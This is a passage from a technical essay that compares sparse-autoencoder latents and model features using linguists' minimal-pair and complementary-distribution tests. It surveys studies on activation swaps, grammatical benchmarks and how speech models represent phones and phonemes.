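Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when the researcher removes each latent. Let F be the part of the network that turns the activation into the output. The effect of removing latent j from input x is:

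eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − fⱼ(x) dⱼ) − F(a(x))

This is a list of changes, one for each number in the output. The similarity of two latents is then:

E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[‖eⱼ‖²] E[‖eₖ‖²])

It ranges from −1, for exactly opposite effects on every input, to 1.

Decoder similarity is the closest of the three to phonetic similarity, and it has the same limitation, which is that similar units can still contrast, as the sounds [p] and [b] do. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) grouped about 25,000 latents of the small language model GPT-2 by the angles between their directions, and one group contained latents for days of the week. These latents have similar directions even though the days contrast. For another model, Mistral 7B, the paper used a grouping method that requires a similarity cutoff. When the cutoff was too low, all the latents fell into one group, and when it was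 too high, each latent formed its own.

### Directions and firing can vary independently

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two constructions that decoder similarity and co-activation don't constrain each other. In the first, every activation is a multiple z of one direction g, where z is sometimes above 2 and sometimes not. Two latents share the direction g. One fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and the other fires with strength z when z is greater than 2. Exactly one fires on each input, and together they reproduce every activation perfectly. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0.

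In the second construction, every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One latent has direction g₁ and the other g₂, and both always fire with strength z. The copy is again perfect, but the decoder similarity is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

A simple SAE encoder couldn't produce the first construction, because it can't keep a latent's strength equal to z below the cutoff and then switch the latent off above it. But real activations contain other directions, which an encoder can use to tell contexts apart, so two latents with the same direction could still fire in different contexts.

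### Co-activation limits causal similarity

The output depends on both the latents' directions and how strongly they fire. For a small change to the activation, Suvorikova and colleagues approximate the effect of removing latent j as −fⱼ(x) J dⱼ. The Jacobian J is a table of the rates at which each number in the output changes with each entry of the activation, so J dⱼ is the change in output per unit of latent j.

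If J is the same for every input, the average of the product of the two effects is E[fⱼ fₖ] (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ). Dividing by the average sizes of the effects gives:

linearised causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two output effects. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if the co-activation is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.8, the causal similarity is 0.4. The causal similarity can never be larger in magnitude than the co-activation.

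The cosine of two latents' output effects can differ greatly from the cosine of their decoder directions. Suppose the two directions share a large component u and differ only in a small component v, which one adds and the other subtracts. If v is a tenth the size of u, the cosine of the directions is about 0.98. But if the output depends only on v, the two latents have opposite effects. Conversely, two directions at right angles can have the same effect.

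The factorisation is exact only if the output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. Real networks are not linear, and checking one point is not enough to show that a linear approximation is good. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example F(z) = z + Kz³. At z = 0 the slope is 1 and there is no curvature, so by the linear approximation, subtracting 1 from z should lower F by 1. It actually lowers F by 1 + K, or 11 if K is 10.

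### Two pairs of latents that never fire together

If one latent fires for plural subjects in questions and another fires for plural subjects in statements, and both have the same direction d, their co-activation is 0, so their causal similarity is also 0. This is true even without the linear approximation, because removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so at least one of the two effects is zero on every input.

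Yet if a researcher removes the first latent from a question's activation and adds the second at the same strength, the activation doesn't change. The latents resemble [p] and [pʰ] because they occur in different environments and exchanging them doesn't change the output. The two tests would assign them to one unit, while their causal similarity of 0 suggests that they have nothing in common. Suvorikova and colleagues use a similar arrangement to model feature splitting, the division of one broad feature among several narrower latents.

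A latent that fires on the word *Monday* and one that fires on *Tuesday* never fire on the same token, so their co-activation and causal similarity are again 0. But the two words occur in many of the same surroundings, such as *On ___, she missed her train*, and they mean different things.

Gupta and colleagues swapped days inside Llama-3.1-8B, using each day's average activations instead of latents. Near the start of the network, they gradually moved the activation at the weekday around the circle and measured the model's output at the end of the sentence. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Part of this change was in the probabilities of the weekday names themselves, but when they excluded those names, the pattern was still present, though weaker. The days therefore behave like contrasting units.

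The table adds a third imaginary pair, one latent for French pronouns and another for closing brackets in computer code.

| | Plural subjects in questions and in statements | *Monday* and *Tuesday* | French pronouns and closing brackets in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal similarity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared environments | None | Many | None |
| Output effects | The same | Different | Different |
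| Outcome of the two tests | One unit | Two units | Two units |

Co-activation and causal similarity don't distinguish these pairs. Two latents are in complementary distribution if they never occur in the same surroundings, even at different times. Latents that never fire together can still share surroundings, just as [p] and [b] never occupy the same place in the same utterance but can both come before *-in*.

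Zero co-activation is also very common. If two latents fire independently, each on one token in 10,000, they fire together about once in 100 million tokens, so a researcher who checks a million tokens will usually find no overlap. An SAE with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs, and many of them could show no overlap.

To test for complementary distribution, a researcher could count how often each latent fires in each environment and use Peperkamp and colleagues' divergence to compare the counts. Suppose the environments are questions and statements, and every latent fires 98 times. The two plural latents then have the same divergence as the two phones in the earlier example, about 9.0 nats. If the *Monday* and *Tuesday* latents each fire 49 times in questions and 49 in statements, their divergence is zero.

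The researcher would then have to compare effects separately. Since J varies in a real network, the fairest comparison is to insert each latent on its own, at the same strength, into the same inputs, including some where only one of them normally fires. A linguist does much the same by trying [pʰ] in *spin*.

### How close do existing studies come?

Two studies compare latents by where they fire, which covers part of the test for complementary distribution. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, collected windows of tokens around strong firings of 2,048 latents in GPT-2 Small. They grouped the latents in three ways and checked how often members of a group shared a token type, such as letters, numbers or symbols. Grouping by simple counts of nearby tokens scored 0.854, grouping by a graph of which tokens occur together scored 0.760,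 and grouping by decoder similarity scored 0.754. The token counts had an advantage because the researchers used each latent's most frequent tokens to decide its type. The windows are also centred on the firing token, so they don't clearly separate the unit from its environment.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent a latent by the activations on which it fires most strongly, weighted by firing strength. They compute how far one latent's collection of activations would have to move to match another's. Two latents can score as similar even if they never fire on the same token, which is an advantage over co-activation. But each activation includes the latent's own contribution, which a researcher would have to remove to compare environments alone.

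Other studies exchange units without comparing their environments. Besides the work on weekdays and on *is* and *are*, Leask and colleagues swap latents between a small and a large SAE. Some latents from the large SAE can replace latents in the small one, while others add new information. This is a kind of substitution test, but the measure is how well the SAE performs, not whether the language model's output changes.

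Researchers who study speech networks have used parts of the procedure more directly. Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, used minimal pairs of three-phoneme sequences to evaluate the discrete units a network had learned. They found that this method disadvantaged larger sets of units, while measures applied to whole utterances did not. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examined the codes that a speech compression system assigns to each phoneme. For 14 of 15 phonemes, the codes differed significantly between two sentences, so they seem to represent allophones more than phonemes.

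Some research on language models also treats phonology as something for the models to learn. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies how three models represent the sound pattern that decides between *a* and *an*. After the researchers removed one direction from the models' representations of tokens, a second classifier could no longer detect the pattern better than chance. The researchers knew in advance which property they were looking for, so the experiment doesn't test whether the linguist's procedure could discover it.

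## What do pairs of nearly identical inputs show about a model's features?

Researchers can make a minimal pair for a language model by changing one word in a text. For example, *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators* differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The model computes an activation for each text, and the simplest way to compare the activations is to subtract one from the other.

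### What does subtraction remove?

If an activation is a weighted sum of features, the difference between the activations for two inputs x and x′ is:

a(x′) − a(x) = Σᵢ (fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Any feature with the same strength in both inputs cancels out, which in the example might include features for politics and English text. Only the features whose strengths changed remain, each in proportion to its change. This also removes some interference, because unchanged features no longer contribute to a reading along dᵢ.

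The result depends on where the researcher measures the activations. At the changed word, the difference in activations includes everything that separates the tokens *author* and *authors*, including their spelling and how common they are. The later token *senators* is the same in both texts, so the difference there contains only what the model has carried forward from the subject. Even there, several features may have changed, because their strengths can depend on the whole preceding text.

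### Why can't one pair identify a feature?

Suppose a model has three features in a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). A researcher subtracts the activations for a minimal pair and gets (0.6, 0.8). The third feature may have switched on, but there are other explanations:

| Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 | Change in feature 3 | Sum of the sizes of the changes |
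|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | 2 | 3.4 |

All four rows produce exactly the same difference. The last row is possible because a feature can become weaker, although its strength can't fall below zero. A difference can therefore be explained using negative numbers, which an SAE doesn't allow when it describes a single activation.

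A researcher can choose the third feature because it gives the smallest total, which SAE training also favors. This sparsity assumption fails if the first two features actually changed together. Ruling out more explanations generally requires stronger assumptions, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes in its definitions of identifiability.

More pairs help if they vary enough. If the first two features can change separately, some pairs will differ along (1, 0) and others along (0, 1), and the researcher will see that there are two features. If every pair differs along (0.6, 0.8), the third feature becomes more plausible. But the first two features would produce the same pattern if they always changed in a ratio of three to four, and more such pairs couldn't rule this out.

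Averaging the differences cancels incidental changes that are positive as often as negative. It can also produce a direction that appears in no single pair. If one pair gives (1.2, 0) and another gives (0, 1.6), their average is (0.6, 0.8), which is the third feature's direction even though that feature never changed. The researcher should therefore check whether the individual differences agree before averaging them.

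*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reports a test using word pairs that differ in gender, plurality, comparison, tense or negation. Within each category, the differences had an average correlation above 0.86. This shows that the pairs in a category change much the same thing each time, which could be one feature or several that always change together.

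This problem arises in practice when properties occur together in the data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Researchers estimated nearly the same direction for both properties, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair such as a moustache. Photographs of bearded men without neckties, and of people with neckties but no beards, would help separate the two properties.

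Researchers often compare the average activations of two groups of texts instead of matched pairs, which leaves more room for such mistakes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this on ten concepts, using vectors that push a model's output towards a concept. When about 90% of the texts came from one cluster of topics, the score of one averaging method fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector pointed mostly in the direction of the topic. Removing the topic direction using topic labels gave a score of 0.583. The two texts in a minimal pair usually share a topic, so most of the topic information cancels without labels.

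Another approach is to learn sparse components from the differences themselves, as in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). Under the paper's assumptions, the method can recover a separate vector for each concept, though not the vectors' original order or length. If it recovers only unknown linear mixtures of the concepts, each learned vector may change all of them. To separate the concepts, a researcher then needs pairs for each concept that change it alone. A linguist can find such pairs in a word list, but a researcher who doesn't yet know a model's features can't be sure that a pair changes only one.

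### Do similar contrasts produce similar differences?

In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) subtracted the activations for one sentence in a minimal pair from those for the other, using 104 language models and 150,000 pairs. The pairs cover 67 grammatical phenomena in English, 38 in Chinese and 45 in Russian, with 1,000 pairs for each. The English pairs come from BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One pair is *Anne hasn't respected herself* and *Anne hasn't respected itself*.

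A BLiMP pair is a looser kind of minimal pair than *pin* and *bin*, which are both English words, because one of its sentences breaks a rule. The difference between the two sentences' activations may therefore include a general response to errors or unlikely words, as well as information about the particular rule.

For each sentence, the researchers took activations from five layers at a position near the end. They subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's activation from the grammatical one's, then measured the cosine similarity of these differences across pairs. To compare two models, they found the 1% of pairs most similar to a given pair in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. The average overlap was 47.1% in English, 41.4% in Chinese and 13.9% in Russian, compared with about 1% expected for random lists.

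The differences matched narrow grammatical categories better than broad ones. Pairs that tested the same phenomenon had much more similar differences than pairs that tested different phenomena. BLiMP groups its phenomena into categories such as agreement, and groups those categories into fields such as syntax and semantics. Pairs from the same group still had more similar differences than pairs from different groups, but this gap shrank by about half at each broader level.

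Some of the similarity within a phenomenon may come from the words rather than the grammar. The difference between *Dana hasn't respected herself* and *Dana hasn't respected itself* is very similar to the difference for the pair about Anne, but both pairs replace *herself* with *itself*. Similar differences across pairs that swap different words would be better evidence for a grammatical feature.

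Most of the similarity disappears when the pairs come from different languages and so don't share words. In the model Llama-3.1, English and Chinese pairs about agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to had an average similarity of only 0.049. For words such as *any* and *ever*, which usually need a negative context, the average was 0.018. All three matching categories tested were still more similar than mismatched ones, although in one case the margin was only 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in the benchmarks may differ in more than the intended phenomenon.

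### Which neurons respond to a contrast?

Subtraction can also show which individual neurons distinguish the two inputs. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) scores every neuron in every layer on how reliably it separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences in BLiMP and in COMPS, a benchmark that tests knowledge of concepts and their properties. The score is based on correlations between the neuron's activations at the last token of each sentence.

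In the language model Qwen3, the average score peaked in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle to late layers for conceptual knowledge and phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. When the researchers clustered the most sensitive neurons, some clusters responded to one kind of contrast and others to many. The method doesn't require a separate classifier, which could introduce patterns of its own. But a neuron that separates the pairs well may also respond to unrelated things, and the score doesn't show whether the model uses that neuron.

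Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether language models use certain units, as well as whether those units respond to grammaticality. In seven models, for each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they selected the 1% of activation entries whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The sets selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers instead divided grammatical sentences into two groups at random, the overlap was about 1%.

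They then set the selected entries to zero and measured how often each model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points for randomly chosen entries. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-7B to 20.91 in Gemma 3 4B. In DeepSeek, at least, entries that consistently responded to a contrast did little to help the model distinguish the two sentences.

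The study also covers *determiner-noun agreement*, the rule that words such as *this* and *these* must match the noun that follows. One set of BLiMP pairs breaks the rule by changing the noun, and another by changing the determiner. The entries selected for these two sets overlapped by 86%, the highest overlap between any two phenomena. This makes it less likely that the entries simply respond to a particular word.

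### Can researchers swap one component between two inputs?

A linguist's test replaces one sound with another. A close equivalent in a model is to copy one component of the activation from one input into the model's run on the other input, and see whether the output shifts toward the one the first input gives. Setting an entry to zero is a less close equivalent because it removes something without replacing it.

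Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 English tasks for such swaps. They adapted 28 of the tasks from an earlier set of grammatical tests and kept only pairs in which both sentences are grammatical, just as *pin* and *bin* are both possible words. In one task, the model should follow *The author near the senators* with *is* and *The authors near the senators* with *are*.

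The researchers call the input that receives the component the base, and the one that supplies it the source. They run the model on both and record the activations b and s at the same layer and matching positions. They then choose a direction v of length one and replace the base activation with:

b + ((s − b) · v) v

This gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves its components at right angles to v unchanged. The model then finishes processing the base sentence. If the base has a singular subject and the source has a plural one, a successful swap makes *are* more likely than *is*.

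A swap can show which part of the difference affects the verb, which subtraction can't, though it doesn't show which features changed. If b is (2, 1) and s is (2.6, 1.8), the difference is again (0.6, 0.8). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (2.6, 1). If the model chooses the verb from the first entry alone, this swap has the same effect on the verb as changing the whole sentence, and a swap along (0, 1) has no effect. If the model uses an inner product with (0.6, 0.8), the two swaps produce 36% and 64% of the full change in that product.

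Arora and colleagues measure the swap's success by multiplying the odds of *is* against *are* before the swap by the odds of *are* against *is* afterwards, then taking the logarithm. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. If the swap changes a 90% preference for *is* into a 90% preference for *are*, the score is log(9 × 9), or about 4.4.

### Which methods find a direction that works?

*CausalGym* compares seven ways to choose the direction v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that swapping along it produces the source sentence's next word. A linear probe is a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of input by their activations. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for one kind from the average for the other, and linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference for variation in the activations. Principal component analysis finds the direction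 of greatest variation, and k-means divides the activations into two clusters and connects their centres. Neither of these two methods uses labels for the kind of input. The last method picks a random direction.

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they used 400 training examples and 100 new examples to measure the effect. At every layer, they took the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these values over layers.

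They also needed a control, because DAS can find a direction that changes the output even in a model that hasn't been trained. They repeated the experiment with arbitrary target words, so that a singular subject might have to produce *dog* and a plural subject *give*. Subtracting the effect on this control from the effect on the real task gives a method's selectivity. These are the average results for the largest model:

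| Method | Effect on the real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but much of it comes from training on the output and also appears with arbitrary words. The linear probe has a smaller effect but is more selective. Its selectivity can exceed its effect because some swaps moved the control words in the wrong direction. Linguists avoid the problem with DAS because they don't adjust [pʰ] until a speaker hears the desired word.

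Even a selective swap doesn't single out one direction. If a model's output depends only on the first entry of an activation, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found many such equivalent directions for five output traits in two models. The vectors reliably changed the output as intended, but this didn't show that any one of them was the direction the model uses for the trait.

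The swaps also show that information moves between positions. After *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed*, the next word can be *any*, but after *The athlete that loved the ministers has landed*, it should be *some*. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps were effective at *that* in early layers, at *has* in middle layers and at *landed* in later layers. Early in training, the model passed the information directly from *no* to the end of the sentence. It then acquired the intermediate steps in distinct stages.

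### Does a swap still work in another construction?

A linguist who suspects that two sounds are allophones can swap them in a new environment. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald did something similar with grammatical constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025). In *I know who the man liked*, the word *who* is the object of *liked* but comes earlier, leaving a gap after the verb. The sentence can therefore end there, but *I know that the man liked* needs another word, such as *him*. Linguists think that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions involve the same kind of gap.

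The researchers used DAS to learn a direction from some constructions, then swapped activations along that direction in others. They used seven constructions and two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same possible next words as the main task, but the choice between them depended on whether the verb needs an object, as *liked* does and *ran* doesn't.

In single-clause sentences, the swaps worked significantly better in the other gap constructions than in either control, at every position tested. This suggests that the model uses much the same direction in several constructions. However, the swaps worked less well when one sentence used *who* and the other *what* than when both were about people or both about things. They also worked less well when the researchers learned the direction from single-clause sentences and used it in longer ones.

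In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the experiment on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. They used questions and topicalisation, the construction in *This robot, the student made*. Swaps within questions scored 10.56, and swaps within topicalisation scored 9.79. A direction learned from the other construction scored lower, at 7.82 in questions and 6.21 in topicalisation.

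These scores may be too high because they don't subtract the effect DAS has on arbitrary words. But swaps within questions scored only about 0.8 after one million tokens of training, which suggests that most of the later effect depends on what the model learned. Desai and Nair had expected directions from questions, the more common construction, to work better in the rarer one, but they found the reverse. They also warn that punctuation may have affected the results, because they took some activations from full stops and question marks.

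### What happens when researchers use SAE latents?

DAS learns a new direction for every contrast, while an SAE provides a fixed list of candidate latents before the researcher chooses any pairs. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) adapts sentence pairs from *CausalGym* and translates them into other languages. In one pair, *The parents near the cars* should lead to *were*, and *The parent near the cars* to *was*. The researchers select one latent for each grammatical concept in Llama-3-8B and set it to a multiple of its highest observed strength. They add back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to copy, so that its errors don't affect the comparison. Still, raising a latent to several times its usual strength resembles an exchange between two natural inputs less closely than the swaps in *CausalGym* do.

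Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for latents that detect grammatical errors. They ran BLiMP pairs through SAEs for six language models and gave each latent this score:

Φⱼ = average of (fⱼ in the ungrammatical sentence − fⱼ in the grammatical sentence)

This method also uses subtraction, but on the firing strength of one latent instead of the whole activation. It averages the differences over all pairs and token positions. The researchers then set the highest-scoring latents to zero and measured how the probability of each sentence changed.

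An error detector should pass three tests. Removing it should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random latents does. The removal should barely change the probability of grammatical sentences. It should also make ungrammatical sentences more probable relative to grammatical ones.

Most of the selected latents passed only the first test. In GPT-2, removing the 15 highest-scoring latents raised the log probability of sentences with subject–verb agreement errors by 0.263 on average, but it also raised that of the correct sentences by 0.229. The latents therefore seem to affect the probability of sentences in general. Of the 78 combinations of 13 groups of phenomena and six models, only one passed all three tests with statistical significance.

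The researchers also tried removing only the highest-scoring latent, and grammatical sentences still usually changed, so removing too many latents at once is unlikely to be the only cause of the problem. Hardy and Padó suggest that the score may miss the right latents, that other latents may have absorbed their function, or that the model may spread error detection over several layers. The model may also have no general error detector.

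### Do minimal pairs only confirm known categories?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the contrast before looking for the feature. Someone who trains DAS to swap *is* and *are* will find a direction that affects them, if there is one. The method therefore seems better at confirming familiar grammatical categories than at discovering a model's own units.

This objection is partly right, but the results can still show that one of the researchers' categories doesn't match any grouping in the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that BLiMP's categories differ greatly in how much their members have in common. Phenomena within determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their selected entries with one another on average, compared with 10% with phenomena from other categories. Phenomena involving quantifiers, such as *every* and *few*, shared only about 2% with one another and about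 3% with other categories. No entry was selected for all 67 phenomena.

A category can also be too broad. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that handle relations between things and found no strong set for the relation between products and companies. When they narrowed the relation to cars and the companies that make them, removing the parts they found had a much stronger effect. If they had tested only the broad category, they might have concluded that the model had no specialised parts for any relation within it.

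Some results were also unexpected. Boguraev and colleagues found that the difference between *who* and *what* affects how well swaps work, even though it is not central to the usual linguistic account of gaps. Zhou and colleagues found very similar activation differences for two phenomena involving *any* and *ever*, although BLiMP assigns the two phenomena to different fields.

Still, dividing or merging known categories is easier than finding a feature that nobody has thought to test. A linguist has an advantage here because the words in a list come from speakers, not from the linguist's ideas about contrasts. Two of those words might turn out to be a minimal pair that reveals an unexpected phoneme. Benchmarks such as BLiMP and *CausalGym* contain only the contrasts their designers chose, which limits even methods that don't use the labels, such as principal component analysis and k-means.

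A researcher could follow the linguist's procedure more closely by starting with an SAE's latents and an ordinary collection of text. For each latent, the researcher would find texts where it fires, replace it with other latents there, and then look for what the resulting changes in the output have in common. The researcher wouldn't need to name a contrast first, but could find only units that are already among the SAE's latents.

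## Do speech models keep phonemes apart from their variants?

Speech models are a better place to try the two tests than language models, because linguists have already worked out the phonemes and allophones of many languages, while nobody knows in advance which features the tests should find in a language model. A researcher could group a speech model's activations into units and compare them with a list that linguists made independently of the model.

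Self-supervised speech models, commonly wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, are networks trained on unlabelled audio. HuBERT's training begins with a program that sorts short stretches of sound into 100 clusters (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021). The network receives recordings with some stretches masked and learns to predict the clusters of the missing sounds. The researchers then cluster the network's own activations and train it again to predict the new clusters. The training uses no phoneme or word labels. The network computes one activation for each frame, which is a fiftieth of a second, and a phone usually lasts several frames.

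A speech model can represent a difference between two sounds without treating it as contrastive. To represent the difference, its activations only need to differ consistently between the two sounds. Even a spectrogram represents the difference between [p] and [pʰ]. A model that also captured which differences are contrastive would keep [p] apart from [b] but group it with [pʰ] for English, and would keep all three apart for Hindi.

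### Adding and subtracting phones

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the first question in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. Since [d] and [t] differ in voicing, subtracting the activation for [t] from the one for [d] should leave a voicing vector. Adding this vector to the activation for [p] should then give roughly the activation for [b]:

r([b]) ≈ r([p]) + r([d]) − r([t])

Here r is the average of a phone's activations over all its frames. The equation also works as an analogy about place of articulation, because adding [p] minus [t] to [d] moves the closure to the lips. Every suitable set of four phones therefore gives two analogies.

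The researchers found such sets using PanPhon, a database that describes phones by 21 distinctive features. They chose every set in which the first two phones differ in exactly the same way as the last two. The test portion of a standard collection of English recordings gave 236 sets, and recordings of words in 95 other languages gave 468. Together the sets covered 19 of the 21 features.

An analogy succeeds if the calculated activation is close enough to real recordings of the target phone, as measured by cosine similarity. The similarity must fall between two limits, with no overlap between the 99% confidence intervals. When the target is [b], the upper limit is the average similarity between two recordings of [b], and the lower limit is the average similarity between [b] and other phones.

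The table gives the percentage of successes at each model's best layer. Mel spectrograms and MFCCs are standard acoustic descriptions of a sound's spectrum, computed without a trained network.

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |
| MFCCs, with each phone cut out of the recording first | 67% | 50% |

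All three models learned from English speech, but 68% of the sets from the other languages include a phone that the English recordings lack. WavLM's score of 93% therefore can't depend only on English phonemes. However, the test left out rare sounds, because only 57 of the 567 phones in these recordings occurred at least 50 times.

The MFCCs did better when the researchers cut out each phone before computing them (last row). They then outperformed wav2vec 2.0 on English and both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on the other languages. Some of the regularity must already be in the sound, since voicing changes [p] and [t] in similar ways. The speech models, by contrast, did worse when given only the isolated phone, so they depend partly on the surrounding speech.

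The criterion is also rather lenient, because [p] on its own is probably more similar to [b] than the average phone is. An analogy might succeed even if the voicing vector contributed little. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second test of whether pairs of phones with the same difference in distinctive features also have similar differences in activation. The speech models again did better than the acoustic descriptions, but the researchers could use only 36 of the English sets and 112 of the others for this test.

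### Does it matter whether the pairs are minimal?

Choi and colleagues use "minimal pair" to mean two phones that differ in one distinctive feature, rather than two words. Many of their analogies use phones that differ in several features, such as [b] and [t], which differ in voicing and place. They found no systematic difference between minimal and non-minimal pairs.

The choice of phones matters more for estimating a general voicing vector. The researchers estimated one by subtracting the average activation for all voiceless consonants from the average for all voiced ones. They did the same for other distinctive features, then re-estimated each vector from a single pair of phones. In English, the single-pair vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the full vectors, even with hundreds of recordings of each phone. Vectors estimated from 256 recordings sampled from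 each whole group had a similarity close to 1.

This is probably because a single pair of phones often differs in other ways too, so its vector mixes several properties. More recordings of the same two phones can't separate these properties. The researcher needs different pairs, as with minimal pairs of sentences for a language model.

### Changing a sound gradually

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues multiplied these vectors by numbers between −5 and 5 and added the result to the activations for one phone. They used a vocoder, a network that turns activations back into sound, to hear the effect. They tested eight distinctive features, with 3,000 utterances for each.

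The sounds changed gradually. Adding more of the voicing vector to [b] made voicing begin earlier, eventually while the lips were still closed. Subtracting the vector delayed voicing. Adding the rounding vector to [i] lowered its formants, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no front rounded vowels.

For all eight features, the acoustic measurements changed in the direction that phonetics predicts. Some changes levelled off, for instance when a consonant was already voiced. The researchers used only one type of vocoder, so some of the effects might come from the vocoder and not from the speech model.

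These measurements describe the sound, so they can't show when a listener would hear a different word. As the vibration starts later, an English speaker might switch from hearing /b/ to hearing /p/, and a Hindi speaker might also notice the change from [p] to [pʰ], but the vector has no boundary at either point.

The analogies don't settle the matter either. The English sets had no analogies for aspiration, so they couldn't test the difference between [p] and [pʰ]. The other test combined 95 languages, and a difference that is contrastive in one language may be allophonic in another.

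### Where does a speech model store the environment?

A speech model's activation for one frame also contains information about neighbouring phones. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) repeated the analogies using only the middle frame of each phone. This worked about as well as averaging all the frames, and often better. That frame also supported analogies about the phones immediately before and after, but almost none about phones two places away.

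The researchers then calculated separate vectors for the voicing of the previous, current and next consonant, and did the same for seven other distinctive features. The vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles, so a consonant's own voicing affects the activation differently from the voicing of the consonant before it. The vectors were also shorter for more distant phones.

As a recording moves from a voiceless phone to a voiced one, the activation first indicates that the next phone is voiced, then that the current phone is. On average, this change happens at the boundary that human annotators marked, although the model received no phone boundaries in training. The model may represent neighbouring phones because it learned to fill in masked sounds, and coarticulation makes a missing phone's neighbours useful for predicting it.

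This could help an analyst apply the two tests, which require describing a unit separately from its environment. But it also makes allophones harder to study. Unaspirated [p] in English follows [s], so a classifier could identify it from the part of the activation that represents the previous phone, without using information about the [p] itself.

### *Peak*, *speak* and *beak*

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish phones from phonemes in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*. They used the fact that many English speakers hardly voice a /b/ at the beginning of a word, so it can sound much like the [p] in *speak*.

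| | *peak* | *speak* | *beak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | [pʰ] | [p] | [p] |
| Phoneme | /p/ | /p/ | /b/ |

The researchers trained one classifier to group the stops by phoneme, with *peak* and *speak* together, and another to group them by phone, with *speak* and *beak* together. They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/. A single speaker recorded 26,793 real words and 9,592 invented ones in isolation.

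They added a third group of other sounds that occur between [s] and a vowel, so that the first classifier could not succeed just by detecting a preceding [s]. Both classifiers had to keep this group separate. This control helps but is incomplete, because a classifier could combine the preceding [s] with some other property that distinguishes [p] from the control sounds.

Both classifiers were almost perfect on HuBERT's activations and on the middle layers of a version trained on sounds other than speech. They also did better than chance on a network with random weights. The activations evidently contained enough information for either grouping. A classifier can learn whichever grouping it is trained on, so its success doesn't show which one the model uses.

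Martin and colleagues made the task harder by reducing the speech model's activations to 16 dimensions. In some early layers, grouping by phoneme then worked better than grouping by phone. This doesn't by itself show that the model had learned English phonemes, because grouping by phoneme also worked better in the random network, which had learned nothing about English. The researchers suspect that confounds remain. For example, this speaker's /b/ may not have resembled the [p] in *speak*, which would make grouping by phone unusually difficult.

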